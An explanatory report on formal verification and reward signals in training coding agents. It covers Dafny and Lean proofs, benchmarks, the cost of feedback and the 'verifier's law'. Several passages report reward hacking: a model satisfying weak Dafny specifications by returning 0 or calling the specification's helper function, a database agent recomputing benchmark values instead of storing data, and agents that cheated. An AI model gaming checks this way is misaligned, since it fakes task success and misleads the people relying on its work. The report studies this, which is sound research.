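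In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, programmers write the specification and some hints next to the code, and an automatic solver tries to fill in the rest of the proof. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. Its users spell out more of the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) notes that more automation makes proofs faster to write but limits what they can express.

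A proof checker rejects any program that comes without a usable proof, even if the program is correct. Its false positive rate (FPR), measured against the specification, is therefore almost zero, but its true positive rate (TPR) can be low.

### A sorting function

Suppose a user wants a function that sorts a list of whole numbers. A first attempt at a specification in Dafny might be:

```
method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
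  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
```

Here `s` is the input and `r` is the output. The `ensures` line is a postcondition that requires each number in the output to be no larger than any number after it. A model can satisfy it with the single line `r := [];`, which returns an empty list whatever the input. Nothing in an empty list is out of order, so the proof is valid and Dafny accepts the program, even though the function is useless.

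The specification also has to require that the output has the same elements as the input:

```
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(s)
```

A multiset counts repeated elements. With ordinary sets, a function that turned [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3] would still pass. With both postconditions, every list of whole numbers has exactly one acceptable output.

Insertion sort meets both of them. It takes the numbers one at a time and puts each into its place in the output. To prove this for lists of any length, the programmer supplies a loop invariant, which is a statement that stays true throughout the loop. In this case, the invariant is that after i steps the output is in order and contains exactly the first i numbers of the input. The verifier then checks that:

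1. the invariant holds at the start, when i is 0 and the output is empty;
2. if it holds after i steps, it still holds after the next number goes in;
3. at the end, when i equals the length of the input, it implies both postconditions.

Dafny also checks that the loop stops. The proof uses induction, so a few lines can cover infinitely many lists. But neither postcondition limits running time, so a very slow sort would also pass.

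### What an accepted proof leaves open

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways an accepted program can still be wrong. The first is that the evaluator may miss a violation of the written requirements. A sound proof rules this out, but not the other two. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they wrote down, as with the empty list. The model gap is the difference between the conditions the proof assumes and the real ones. For example, a proof that a database survives a crash may assume that the disk saves data at a point when it doesn't.

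Finding the proof is also difficult in practice. According to Tan, published projects often need three to ten times as much proof as code, and large ones often take experts years.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, thinks AI will remove most of this cost. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), he also argues that a system can learn to game any fixed set of tests but not a proof. This is true if the specification is complete, but a model can exploit gaps in an incomplete one, as seems to have happened in Tan's experiments.

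### Training a model on Dafny's verdicts

For a master's thesis at MIT in May 2026, Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a variant of GRPO on 618 programming problems with Dafny specifications, and held out another 265. The reward had three levels:

- 1 if the program compiled, verified and passed a check for cheating;
- 0.1 if it compiled and passed the cheating check but didn't verify;
- 0 otherwise.

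The cheating check looked for altered preconditions and postconditions, and for commands such as `assume false`, which lets Dafny prove anything. The partial reward gave the model something to learn from early on, when almost nothing verified.

Over about 199,662 calls to the verifier, the average reward on the held-out problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581, then fell to 0.539 by the end. The average reward on the training problems ended at 0.752.

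Partial credit explains little of this rise. Even if every program that failed verification had compiled, about 49% of the held-out programs must have verified to produce an average of 0.539. The larger problem was that some specifications could be satisfied without solving the problem. Tan inspected the logged attempts at five held-out problems. In one, the only postcondition was that the result must not be negative, and the model returned 0. Another asked for the remaining area of a farm, and its specification contained a helper function that computed the answer, so the model called that function. The cheating check allowed both because the model hadn't changed the specification. Tan calls this specification hacking. Five problems are too few to show how common it was, but a weak postcondition accepts the same wrong program every time, so it produces the systematic kind of false positive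 that did lasting damage in Egashira and colleagues' experiments.

Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a wider set of 2,334 Dafny tasks, and kept the 1,149 whose specifications seemed faithful to the task, didn't reveal too much of the answer and weren't trivial. Training on these went much worse, with the held-out reward rising from 0.003 to 0.247 and then falling to 0.097. The thesis describes the final figure as a verified pass rate of 9.7%, but it is the average staged reward. A model whose programs all compiled but never verified would score 0.1, so the true pass rate could be anywhere from about zero to 9.7%.

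One reason for the poor result is that the cleaner tasks gave less signal. If the model solves a task with probability p and the reward is pass or fail, the chance that a group of K attempts contains both passes and failures is

1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K

If the model solves a task with probability p, a group of eight attempts has a 99% chance of including both successes and failures when p is 0.5, but only an 8% chance when p is 0.01. Removing the weak specifications made the rewards more trustworthy, but also removed many of the tasks the model sometimes solved.

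The last experiment used a larger model, Qwen3-30B, and allowed up to four tries per problem, with Dafny's error messages provided after each failure. Success on try t received a reward of 0.75^(t−1), which favored earlier successes. The share of held-out problems verified within four tries rose from 5.4% before training to 31.1% at the end. This is a better measure of progress than the thesis's headline comparison of 9.7% with 31.1%, which also reflects changes in the model, number of tries and metric.

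Training mainly improved the model's first try, and the error messages seem to have helped very little. In the held-out logs, the model recovered from only 3 of 233 failed first tries. In the training logs, it often responded to a failure by submitting an almost empty edit.

De Moura argues that solver-based tools give AI nothing to learn from because they return only a pass or a fail, whereas Lean shows what remains to be proved after each step. But Dafny, which is also solver-based, can identify the postcondition or invariant that failed. Tan did get better results from feedback in Lean, where a system that split proofs into smaller goals and revised failed ones raised the pass rate on a pilot set from 46.2% to 69.2% without further training. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so they don't settle which language gives more useful feedback.

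### Benchmarks of verified code

Benchmarks in this area differ in how much the model has to write. Most of the entries below come from a comparison in *P³* (2026), which introduced Lean4Commit0. *AlgoVeri* (2026) uses classical algorithms as tasks in Dafny, Lean and Verus (a tool for verifying Rust programs). *AxDafny* (2026) introduced LCB-Pro-Dafny.

| Benchmark | Language | What the model writes | Source of the tasks |
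| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verina | Lean | Specification, code and proof | Manually curated |
| CLEVER | Lean | Specification, code and proof | HumanEval |
| Vericoding | Several | Code and proof | 12,504 specifications from HumanEval, APPS and others |
| AlgoVeri | Dafny, Verus, Lean | Code and proof | Classical algorithms |
| LCB-Pro-Dafny | Dafny | Code and proof | LiveCodeBench-Pro |
| Lean4Commit0 | Lean | Code and proof | Real GitHub libraries |

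Tan quotes results for Vericoding's Dafny tasks, where models had five attempts on most tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 verified 67.5%, GPT-5 mini 66.9% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 38.2%. Between them, the models tested solved 82.2% of the tasks. These models date from 2025, and current ones would very likely score higher. On Verina, Tan's Lean system solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks. Tan also built Dalek-Bench from a project to verify a cryptography library written in Rust. Early results there were weak, so verifying code inside a large project was still much harder than verifying a short function.

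The Vericoding scores probably overstate how often the models did the intended task. Tan's filter removed about half of the Dafny tasks, though some of those were just too easy, and the ratings came from a single model. A benchmark can guard against weak specifications by also running ordinary tests. *AxDafny* compiles each verified program to Python and runs it on the contest's tests under a time limit, which should catch both a program that always returns 0 and a correct sort that is far too slow. Work on measuring the specifications directly is recent. *DafnyCert*, on certifying how strong a Dafny specification is, appeared in November 2026.

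### A compression library with a proof

The best-known verified program written by AI is lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. De Moura reports that Kim Morrison, a colleague at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude write it with little human guidance, and that Claude had no special training in proofs. Claude first wrote a readable version in Lean, which passed zlib's existing tests, and then proved theorems about it. The main theorem is that compressing data smaller than 1 GiB and then decompressing it returns the original, at every compression level. De Moura attributes the size limit to the way Claude built the proof.

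This theorem has the same weakness as the first sorting specification. A pair of functions that returned the data unchanged would satisfy it. The existing tests still matter because the theorem doesn't require the output to be smaller or to follow the zlib format.

Gopinathan, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, looked for faults that the proofs had missed. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation, so that a Claude agent wouldn't know the code was verified, and had it attack the library with fuzzers, programs that generate huge numbers of unusual inputs. In about 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the library's own Lean code. Lean's type system deserves part of the credit, since it rules out many such errors whatever theorems a programmer proves. But the agent found two bugs outside the verified code:

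- The part that reads ZIP archives had no theorems at all. It trusted the size given in a file's header, so a 156-byte file that claimed to contain several exabytes made the program run out of memory.
- Lean's runtime, which every Lean program relies on, reserves 24 + n bytes for an array of n bytes. If n is close to 2⁶⁴, the sum wraps round to a small number, and the program can then write past the end of a tiny block of memory.

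The archive reader lacked a specification, while the runtime bug broke an assumption behind every proof about a running Lean program.

Feedback from formal proofs also depends on the checker being correct. Lean's kernel is only a few thousand lines long, and independently written versions can cross-check it. Even so, *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a LessWrong post, records a $256 bet between its authors on a conjecture about a soundness bug, a flaw that would let Lean accept a proof of something false. The one betting that it will happen expects heavy investment in training models against proof checkers, and points out that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat.

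Agents repeatedly rewrote the first version of lean-zip for speed. To protect its behaviour, they could keep a change only if the proof still worked. In a separate speed benchmark cited in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026), lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust library. Other libraries were still faster, and lean-zip used more memory.

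The same combination works especially well when the specification fully determines the output, as in FizzBuzz, a counting game in which "Fizz" replaces multiples of 3 and "Buzz" multiples of 5. In *FizzBuzz at the Frontier* (Gopinathan, 2026), agents wrote 1,053 lines of assembly code to print the game's output, with one Lean theorem covering every byte. Even the program's slowest run, at 334 GB per second, beat the fastest human-written program on the same machine.

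### The database that didn't store its data

Ion Stoica, a researcher at Berkeley, has told a conference about an agent that made a database six times faster. Krentsel and colleagues, including Stoica, give the first-hand account. The agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. Its version passed every correctness test. But the benchmark's values followed a predictable pattern, and the program recalculated them on request instead of storing them. The problem therefore went beyond durability, which is whether stored data survives a crash.

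The researchers identify both of their gaps. Nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever values its users supply, which the researchers admit hadn't occurred to them, and the benchmark's values were unlike real data. They argue that a proof would have closed neither gap. This is true of a proof that the code meets the requirements as written, but a common specification for such a store is that a read returns the value last written under that name. A proof of this would have to cover all possible values, so the agent's trick would fail. Proving that values survive a power cut would need another postcondition and an assumption about the disk.

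In an earlier paper on building such databases with AI, *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (2026), members of the same group relied on better testing instead. Their system, Jitskit, includes an adversarial auditor that searches for faults, and the databases it built had to pass the extra tests that resulted. The databases still outperformed the best existing database in all 18 configurations, by up to 4.6 times. Claude Code without this system either cheated or produced databases that performed 1.3 to 5.4 times worse.

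Developers who want to speed up an existing program may not need to write a full specification. De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification and proving that the fast one behaves identically. The farm problem in Tan's training data was accidentally specified in a similar way, and the model called the slow version. Doing so would not help an agent that also had to pass a speed test. For the key-value store, requiring a proof that the new version returned the same values as the old one would have exposed the trick, even though nobody had thought to specify that the database must store its data.

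## The cost and delay of feedback

Even a verifier that makes no mistakes can limit training, because each verdict takes time and money and may provide very little information. A test suite can evaluate only a finished attempt, which may take a coding agent hours to produce.

### Where the time goes

A training attempt uses resources at four steps: the developer prepares an environment, the agent works in it, the verifier checks the result, and the training system updates the model.

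Developers do part of the verification work only once per task. For *CodeMidas*, which builds tasks from existing code, researchers checked each environment by running it six times, each in a fresh container. *The Midas Touch for Code* (Maier, 2026) reports that only 5,545 of 22,575 candidate tasks passed all the filters.

Every attempt also needs its own copy of the environment. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) uses 128 isolated copies for each update, eight for each of 16 tasks. *VerlTool* (2025), a training system for agents that use tools, reports that its main bottleneck was disk access while containers started. One remedy is to fetch files only when the agent needs them. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cites measurements in which containers read only 4% to 13% of the data packaged for them.

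Running the agent usually takes the most time. In Reflection AI's training run, the median attempt took about 12 minutes, and about 2% took more than an hour. At its largest, the run used 8,576 graphics processors (GPUs) to generate attempts, about 82% of the total, and 1,920 to update the model. The company's whole campaign produced over 100 million attempts in four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs, or roughly four GPU-minutes per attempt. Many of those attempts were at mathematics and other non-software tasks, and the GPU-minutes figure excludes the separate machines that ran the environments.

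Ordinary tests are comparatively quick. *VerlTool* allows up to 5 minutes to compute the reward and 20 minutes for a whole attempt. For small bug fixes, then, developers mostly wait for the agent rather than the tests.

### Speeding up half of the loop

The balance changes as writing gets faster. Suppose writing a change takes 60 minutes and checking it takes 30. If writing becomes ten times faster, the loop shrinks from 90 minutes to 36, which is only 2.5 times faster. Even instant writing would make it only 3 times faster. For a writing time W, a checking time C and writing that is s times faster:

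speed-up of the loop = (W + C) / (W/s + C)

Once writing takes 6 minutes, halving the checking time cuts the loop to 21 minutes, while making writing another ten times faster would cut it only to about 31.

Checking already uses more tokens than writing when a system relies on other models to pick one of many attempts. Han and colleagues counted about 850,000 tokens to generate 16 attempts with DeepSWE, Together AI's agent, and 1,035,000 to check them. A model that read every attempt from start to finish used most of the checking tokens.

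LatentSift filters attempts using the agent's own activations, so another model has to read only the attempts that pass. It averages the activations separately for the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the output it received, then compares them with stored activations from 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed training attempts. Half of an attempt's score depends on whether it resembles the successes more than the failures for all three, and a small trained scorer supplies the other half.

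This cut the number of tokens used for checking by 62%, to about 392,000, and the total for generating and checking by about a third. But with the R2E-Gym agent, the much simpler rule of keeping the attempts with the fewest steps worked nearly as well, leading to a success rate of 47.6%, compared with 47.7% for LatentSift. With DeepSWE the gap was larger, with 58.4% for the simpler rule and 60.1% for LatentSift. LatentSift also needs access to the model's activations, so developers can't use it with a model that is available only through a company's online service.

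### Learning from an older model's attempts

In the simplest training schedule, the system waits for every attempt in a batch to finish before it updates the model. If 2% of attempts take more than an hour and their durations are independent, a batch of 128 has a 92% chance of including at least one that long. At Reflection AI, about one update in five used an attempt that had taken more than six hours.

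Asynchronous training avoids the wait by having some machines keep generating attempts while others update the model on those that have finished. The drawback is that the attempts come from an older version of the model, and what worked for that version may not work for the current one.

In Reflection AI's run, tokens were on average five updates old when the trainer used them. The system also replaced the model's weights during attempts, so several versions could contribute to one patch. After each replacement, the new version had to reprocess the whole conversation before its next turn.

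To measure the effect of outdated attempts, the company computed the KL divergence between the model that wrote the attempts and the model in training. The divergence is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to the next token. The median was 0.00022 per token, compared with 0.000087 just after a restart, when the attempts were fresh. Outdated attempts therefore more than doubled the mismatch, but it stayed small and training was stable. The largest source of staleness was that attempts in the same group came from different versions of the model, which makes the group's average a less exact baseline.

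Asynchronous training can also change which attempts the model learns from. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) notes that the order in which attempts finish affects what goes into each batch. Reflection AI discards attempts that miss a deadline, and drops a group if too few of its attempts finish. The model could therefore learn to favor a fast method over a slower one that works more often. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) partly corrects for this by multiplying each attempt's contribution to the update by the time its program took to run. This offsets the tendency of quick programs to finish, and so be counted, more often.

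### How little one verdict says

A pass/fail verdict is most informative when the result is hard to predict. If the model passes with probability p, a verdict carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

One bit is the information in a fair coin toss. The table also shows how often a group of eight attempts contains both passes and failures, because GRPO learns only from these mixed groups. The last column gives the total agent time per mixed group if each attempt takes 12 minutes.

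| Chance of passing | Bits per verdict | Groups with both results | Agent time per useful group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.00 | 99% | 1.6 hours |
| 10% | 0.47 | 57% | 2.8 hours |
| 1% | 0.08 | 8% | 21 hours |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.8% | 8 days |

When each attempt has a 1% chance of success, about 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses 64 attempts per task, which raises the chance of at least one success on such a task to 47%. Splitting those 64 attempts evenly among eight equally hard tasks would produce slightly more groups with at least one success, 0.62 on average compared with 0.47. Developers mostly avoid the problem by choosing tasks of suitable difficulty. Reflection AI filtered several million tasks down to nearly one million by removing those on which all or most attempts got the same result.

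In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares these verdicts with the feedback in pretraining. Ord estimates that a model in pretraining gets about 3 bits of information from every token. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets a single bit, and an agent working on a long task may write a million. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning on the longest tasks provides about a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining.

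Ord acknowledges that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. The bits also differ in value. Much of the information in pretraining concerns details such as the exact wording of a hasty website comment, while knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful.

Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning makes models much better at the trained tasks but adds little breadth. Reflection AI has some evidence against this. Its model's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 before the run included any search tasks. This gain outside the trained subjects may reflect general persistence and reasoning more than new knowledge.

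*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a follow-up by Ord, estimates from OpenAI's benchmark data that matching the gain from 100 times more computation at run time typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Ord expected such increases to become impractical soon. Reflection AI saw no plateau by the end of its training run, but one run covers too small a range to test that estimate.

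### Getting more out of failures

A test's pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, but a failed test also produces an error message, often with the line where the program crashed. *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu et al., 2026) trains a model to use this information. When an attempt fails, the system restores the project to its original state and starts a second attempt, with the failed patch and the test output in the prompt. Each attempt keeps its own reward, so success on the second doesn't raise the reward for the first. The group's average reward includes both attempts.

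They trained Qwen3.5-4B on 4,518 tasks, once this way and once with ordinary GRPO, and tested both versions on SWE-bench Verified. The last two columns show the share of failed first attempts that a second attempt fixed, with and without the feedback:

| Training | Solved on first attempt (%) | Failures fixed with feedback (%) | Failures fixed by starting afresh (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.9 | 11.6 | 13.7 |
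| GRPO | 38.9 | 15.7 | 18.6 |
| FC-SWE | 41.7 | 19.0 | 17.0 |

Without the special training, feedback made the second attempt worse, perhaps because seeing the failed patch led the model to repeat its mistake. Even the trained model did worse than a fresh start, fixing 15.7%, when it saw the failed patch without the test output.

In the paper's main comparison, FC-SWE solves 52.8% of problems within two attempts and GRPO solves 48.5%, with both models receiving feedback. But the GRPO model does better without feedback. Based on the table, a fresh second attempt would bring its total to about 50.3%, reducing FC-SWE's advantage from 4.3 points to 2.5. The two-attempt scores also rely on running the benchmark's own tests between attempts, and a user with a new bug wouldn't have those tests.

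The improvement on the first attempt doesn't depend on those tests at run time, but FC-SWE used up to twice as many training attempts per update. When Liufu and colleagues trained a model with the extra attempts but without the failure information, it solved 40.4% on the first attempt, so about half of the 2.8-point gain over GRPO may come from the extra attempts alone. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which copies the environment at selected steps of an attempt and tries an alternative from there, similarly warns that equal numbers of ordinary attempts don't mean equal computation.

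*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to learn more from failed attempts without running the environment again. The model in training compares pairs of its own failed attempts at the same task and picks the one that made more useful progress, for instance by searching the right part of the project. The system turns these choices into rewards between −0.15 and 0.15, so a failed attempt can never score as high as a successful one.

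With Qwen3-14B, this raised accuracy on SWE-bench Verified from 32.1% to 34.7%. With the larger Qwen3-32B, the gain of 1.1 points was within the variation between test runs. In a shorter 14B experiment, the method reached 33.2%, compared with 30.9% for random rewards of the same size and 31.0% for no extra reward. So the gain came from the rankings and not just from added variation in the rewards.

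The method gives the model the maintainers' fix when it compares attempts, which limits the method to tasks with a known solution. It could also do harm on broken tasks. If a faulty test rejects every correct patch, ordinary GRPO leaves the weights unchanged. With this method, the same group of attempts produces an update, which may push the model toward attempts that resemble the maintainers' fix. Zhang and colleagues' audit of SWE-Gym suggests this would happen often.

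### Partial credit for large programs

With pass/fail rewards, an agent may never succeed on a very large task. In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), agents get a working program and its documentation, but not its source code, and must rebuild the program. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. An agent has up to six hours and 1,000 steps. It can run the original program freely but never sees the tests, which total 248,853, with a median of 770 per program.

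None of the nine models tested in May 2026 passed every test for any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost an average of $27.09 per attempt, so a group of eight attempts would cost about $217. With a pass/fail reward, a model would learn nothing from those eight attempts.

Rewarding the share of tests passed would give the model something to learn from. A count between 0 and 770 can carry up to 9.6 bits of information, compared with 1 for a pass-or-fail verdict. But Yang and colleagues warn that this share is a poor measure of how much of the program works, and that a single failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw. Vetto, a company with its own version of the benchmark, adds in *ProgramBench Vetted* that duplicate tests count the same behaviour several times. A model trained on this reward could earn most of it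 by copying the help text and simple commands while leaving the difficult core unfinished.

There is also evidence that partial credit isn't always necessary, or even helpful. *CodeMidas* trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 with pass/fail rewards on smaller tasks, keeping only those the model sometimes solved. According to Maier, the share of ProgramBench programs for which the model passed nearly all the tests rose from 4.5% to 21.5%. Reflection AI compared the two kinds of reward on prompts with about 22 requirements each. Fully correct answers were more common when it rewarded only answers that met every requirement than when it rewarded the average score across requirements. Those prompts were for writing and similar work, not code, and the model must have met every requirement often enough to learn from its successes.

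### Results that take days or months

If each attempt takes a day and the system waits for it to finish before updating the model, a four-week training run has time for only 28 updates. Asynchronous training allows more, but the model may have changed a great deal by the time an attempt finishes. Ord quotes the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, who points out that a model learning to manage month-long projects would get one bit of feedback per month.

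Developers can divide a long task into steps and check each one, as Zeng and colleagues did in their benchmark. The agent gets feedback sooner, but someone has to define the steps, and an agent can pass the early steps with a design that makes the later ones harder.

Maintainability is difficult to check early because it depends on changes that nobody has requested yet. In ProgramBench, the models tended to put whole programs into single files with long functions, unlike the human originals. This doesn't affect the test results because the tests check only what the program does. The problems appear when someone has to change the code, and by then it may be hard to tell whether the original design or a later edit caused them.

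Training on the history of existing projects is one way to avoid the wait. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) builds training data from chains of pull requests, so that an agent has to deal with a project as it develops. The history already shows what happened after earlier changes, but people made most of those changes, and it can't show how well the model's own design would have worked over time.

A developer could simulate later work on the code by having an agent make five further changes to each finished attempt and counting how many succeed. If the original attempt and each change take 12 minutes, one verdict would take 72 minutes of agent time instead of 12. The test would also measure how easily an agent, rather than a person, can work with the code.

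## Which fields improve fastest

If weak checks hold coding agents back, fields with good checks should improve faster than fields without them. The AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a similar "verifier's rule" in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, an essay published on Wei's personal website in July 2025. The rule is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. Wei also predicts that AI will eventually solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

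A task is easy to verify, in Wei's sense, if it meets five conditions:

1. People agree on what counts as a good solution.
2. Checking a solution takes only seconds.
3. It is possible to check many solutions at the same time.
4. The verdict closely follows the solution's true quality, with little noise.
5. The check can rank solutions by how good they are, and not only pass or fail them.

These conditions can change. Wei points out that people can make a contest problem easy to verify by preparing the answer, and a program by writing thorough tests.

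### What would count against the rule

An unsolved task can't refute the claim that AI will solve every checkable task, because the claim has no deadline and the task may turn out to be impossible. The claim about ease of training is more useful because it implies a comparison between fields. If fields have similar amounts of data and investment, and progress is measured in the same way, those that meet more of the conditions should improve faster. A field should also improve faster than it did before once it gains a good automatic check.

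The rule would be in doubt if models improved as quickly at judging research ideas as at competitive programming, or if a field with excellent checks stalled despite heavy training. Finding that models are worse than people at some uncheckable task would not by itself support the rule, because they may have started from a lower level and be catching up just as fast. Much of the evidence below measures levels of ability, and only some of it measures rates of improvement.

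### Four tasks compared

| Condition | Factoring a large number | Proving a theorem in Lean | Fixing a bug | Proposing research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed truth | Yes | Yes, given the formal statement | Mostly | Experts often disagree |
| Fast checking | Almost instant | Fast for short proofs | Usually minutes | Months, if anyone runs the study |
| Checking at scale | Yes | Yes | Yes, with an environment for each attempt | No |
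| Low noise | Yes | Yes | Tests make both kinds of error | No |
| Graded quality | No | No | Roughly, by share of tests passed | Yes, but with noisy scores |

Factoring and formal proof fail the fifth condition, since a proof with one wrong step is invalid. Yet AI has made some of its most striking advances in mathematics. Wei points out that although most benchmarks score each problem as right or wrong, averaging over many problems still gives a graded measure. Training does something similar when it compares several attempts at each of thousands of problems. The fifth condition is therefore probably the least important, at least when the model can already solve some of the problems.

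*Rethinking verifiability* describes another difference, which the table doesn't show. Some problems can be checked without an answer key, such as a coding task that comes with tests, while others, such as contest mathematics, need one. A developer can train on both kinds, but nobody has an answer key for a new problem, so only a check that works without one can help the model search for a solution. Multiplication and Lean can both check answers to problems that nobody has solved before, so they are useful for breaking records as well as for training.

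### Factoring and mathematics

The security of RSA encryption depends on how hard it is to factor a large number into two primes. The record for factoring one of the public RSA challenge numbers had stood at 829 bits since 2020. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude*, it was broken twice in September 2026. Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits with the company's agent Devin, and 16 days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude. Either result can be checked with one multiplication.

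This fits the rule but is weak evidence for it. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, then ran it on idle machines. By the usual formula for the best known method, factoring an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much computation as factoring an 829-bit one, and more hardware could supply much of that. Multiplying the factors also checks only the final answer, so while the agents were working on the software, they needed other checks, such as whether it still ran correctly and how fast it was.

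Mathematics gives broader evidence. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that computing a quantity called the permanent for large tables of numbers takes unreasonably many additions and multiplications. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that both proofs come with versions for the proof checker Lean.

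A computer can check a proof before people understand it. Landymore (2026), in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved One of the Toughest Math Problems*, reported that mathematicians were struggling to follow OpenAI's computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The search for proofs would be far slower if people had to approve every attempt.

Still, a Lean version of a finished proof doesn't show that the model learned to find the proof by training on Lean's feedback. Models also learn from problems with known numerical answers, as in *Tulu 3*, and from human-written mathematics. Lean also doesn't help choose which theorems are worth proving.

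### Time horizons on checkable tasks

METR measures progress on software tasks by comparing models with people. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to each model's results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. One way to write the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time.

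The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

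Equal multiples may also represent unequal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

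Performance at work looks less impressive than performance on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time with figures from inside two AI companies. The benchmark-based estimate was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This fits the rule, since real research tasks are harder to check. But they are also messier in other ways, such as depending on context that the agent doesn't have, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of checkability alone.

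### Research judgment

METR's November report also covers tasks that are hard to score, and Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on those too. This counts against a strong version of the rule, in which progress happens only where checks are good, but it is compatible with progress being slower elsewhere.

Models still do poorly at some of these tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, METR had models design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

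The most direct test of judgment is about AI safety research. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers scored research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, using only scores that the researchers were strongly confident in. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher.

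Before the discussions, the experts' estimated agreement was only 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Keeping only confident judgments made after discussion raised it to 68%, and requiring the two-point difference raised it further, so the 77% figure describes agreement on fairly clear cases. The labels are also opinions about proposals that nobody had carried out. *rTaste* (2026), a study of how well agents choose experiments, notes that such opinions can change once somebody does the work.

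When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it. The newer models do not appear to have improved, but 92 pairs are too few to be sure. The standard error is about 5 percentage points for each model's score and about 7 for the difference between two models' scores, so the test would usually miss a true improvement of 10 points. Baig and colleagues themselves say the sample makes it hard to rank the models.

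They also found that Fable 5 was right on 69% of 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, the model got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. That would be a narrower fault than a general lack of judgment, and probably easier to correct.

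Studies of the ideas that models propose give mixed results:

- *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared models' proposals with research that people went on to do. Neither newer models nor more context closed the gap. Matching the human record is an imperfect standard, since a good idea might have no match, but reviewers also expected the unmatched proposals to be the least likely to succeed.
- In *rTaste*, six models each read a new paper and proposed five cheap experiments. About three in five met the study's standard for the four larger models, compared with about one in five for the two smaller ones. The models were worse at judging their own proposals than at making them.
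- *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* cites results from Anthropic in which an AI's suggestion for the next step in a research project beat the human's in 50% of cases, and later in 60%.

Choosing the next step is a smaller decision than choosing a whole project, and its results often come sooner. The *rTaste* and Anthropic results suggest that models can improve at parts of research judgment, even if TASTE can't detect the improvement.

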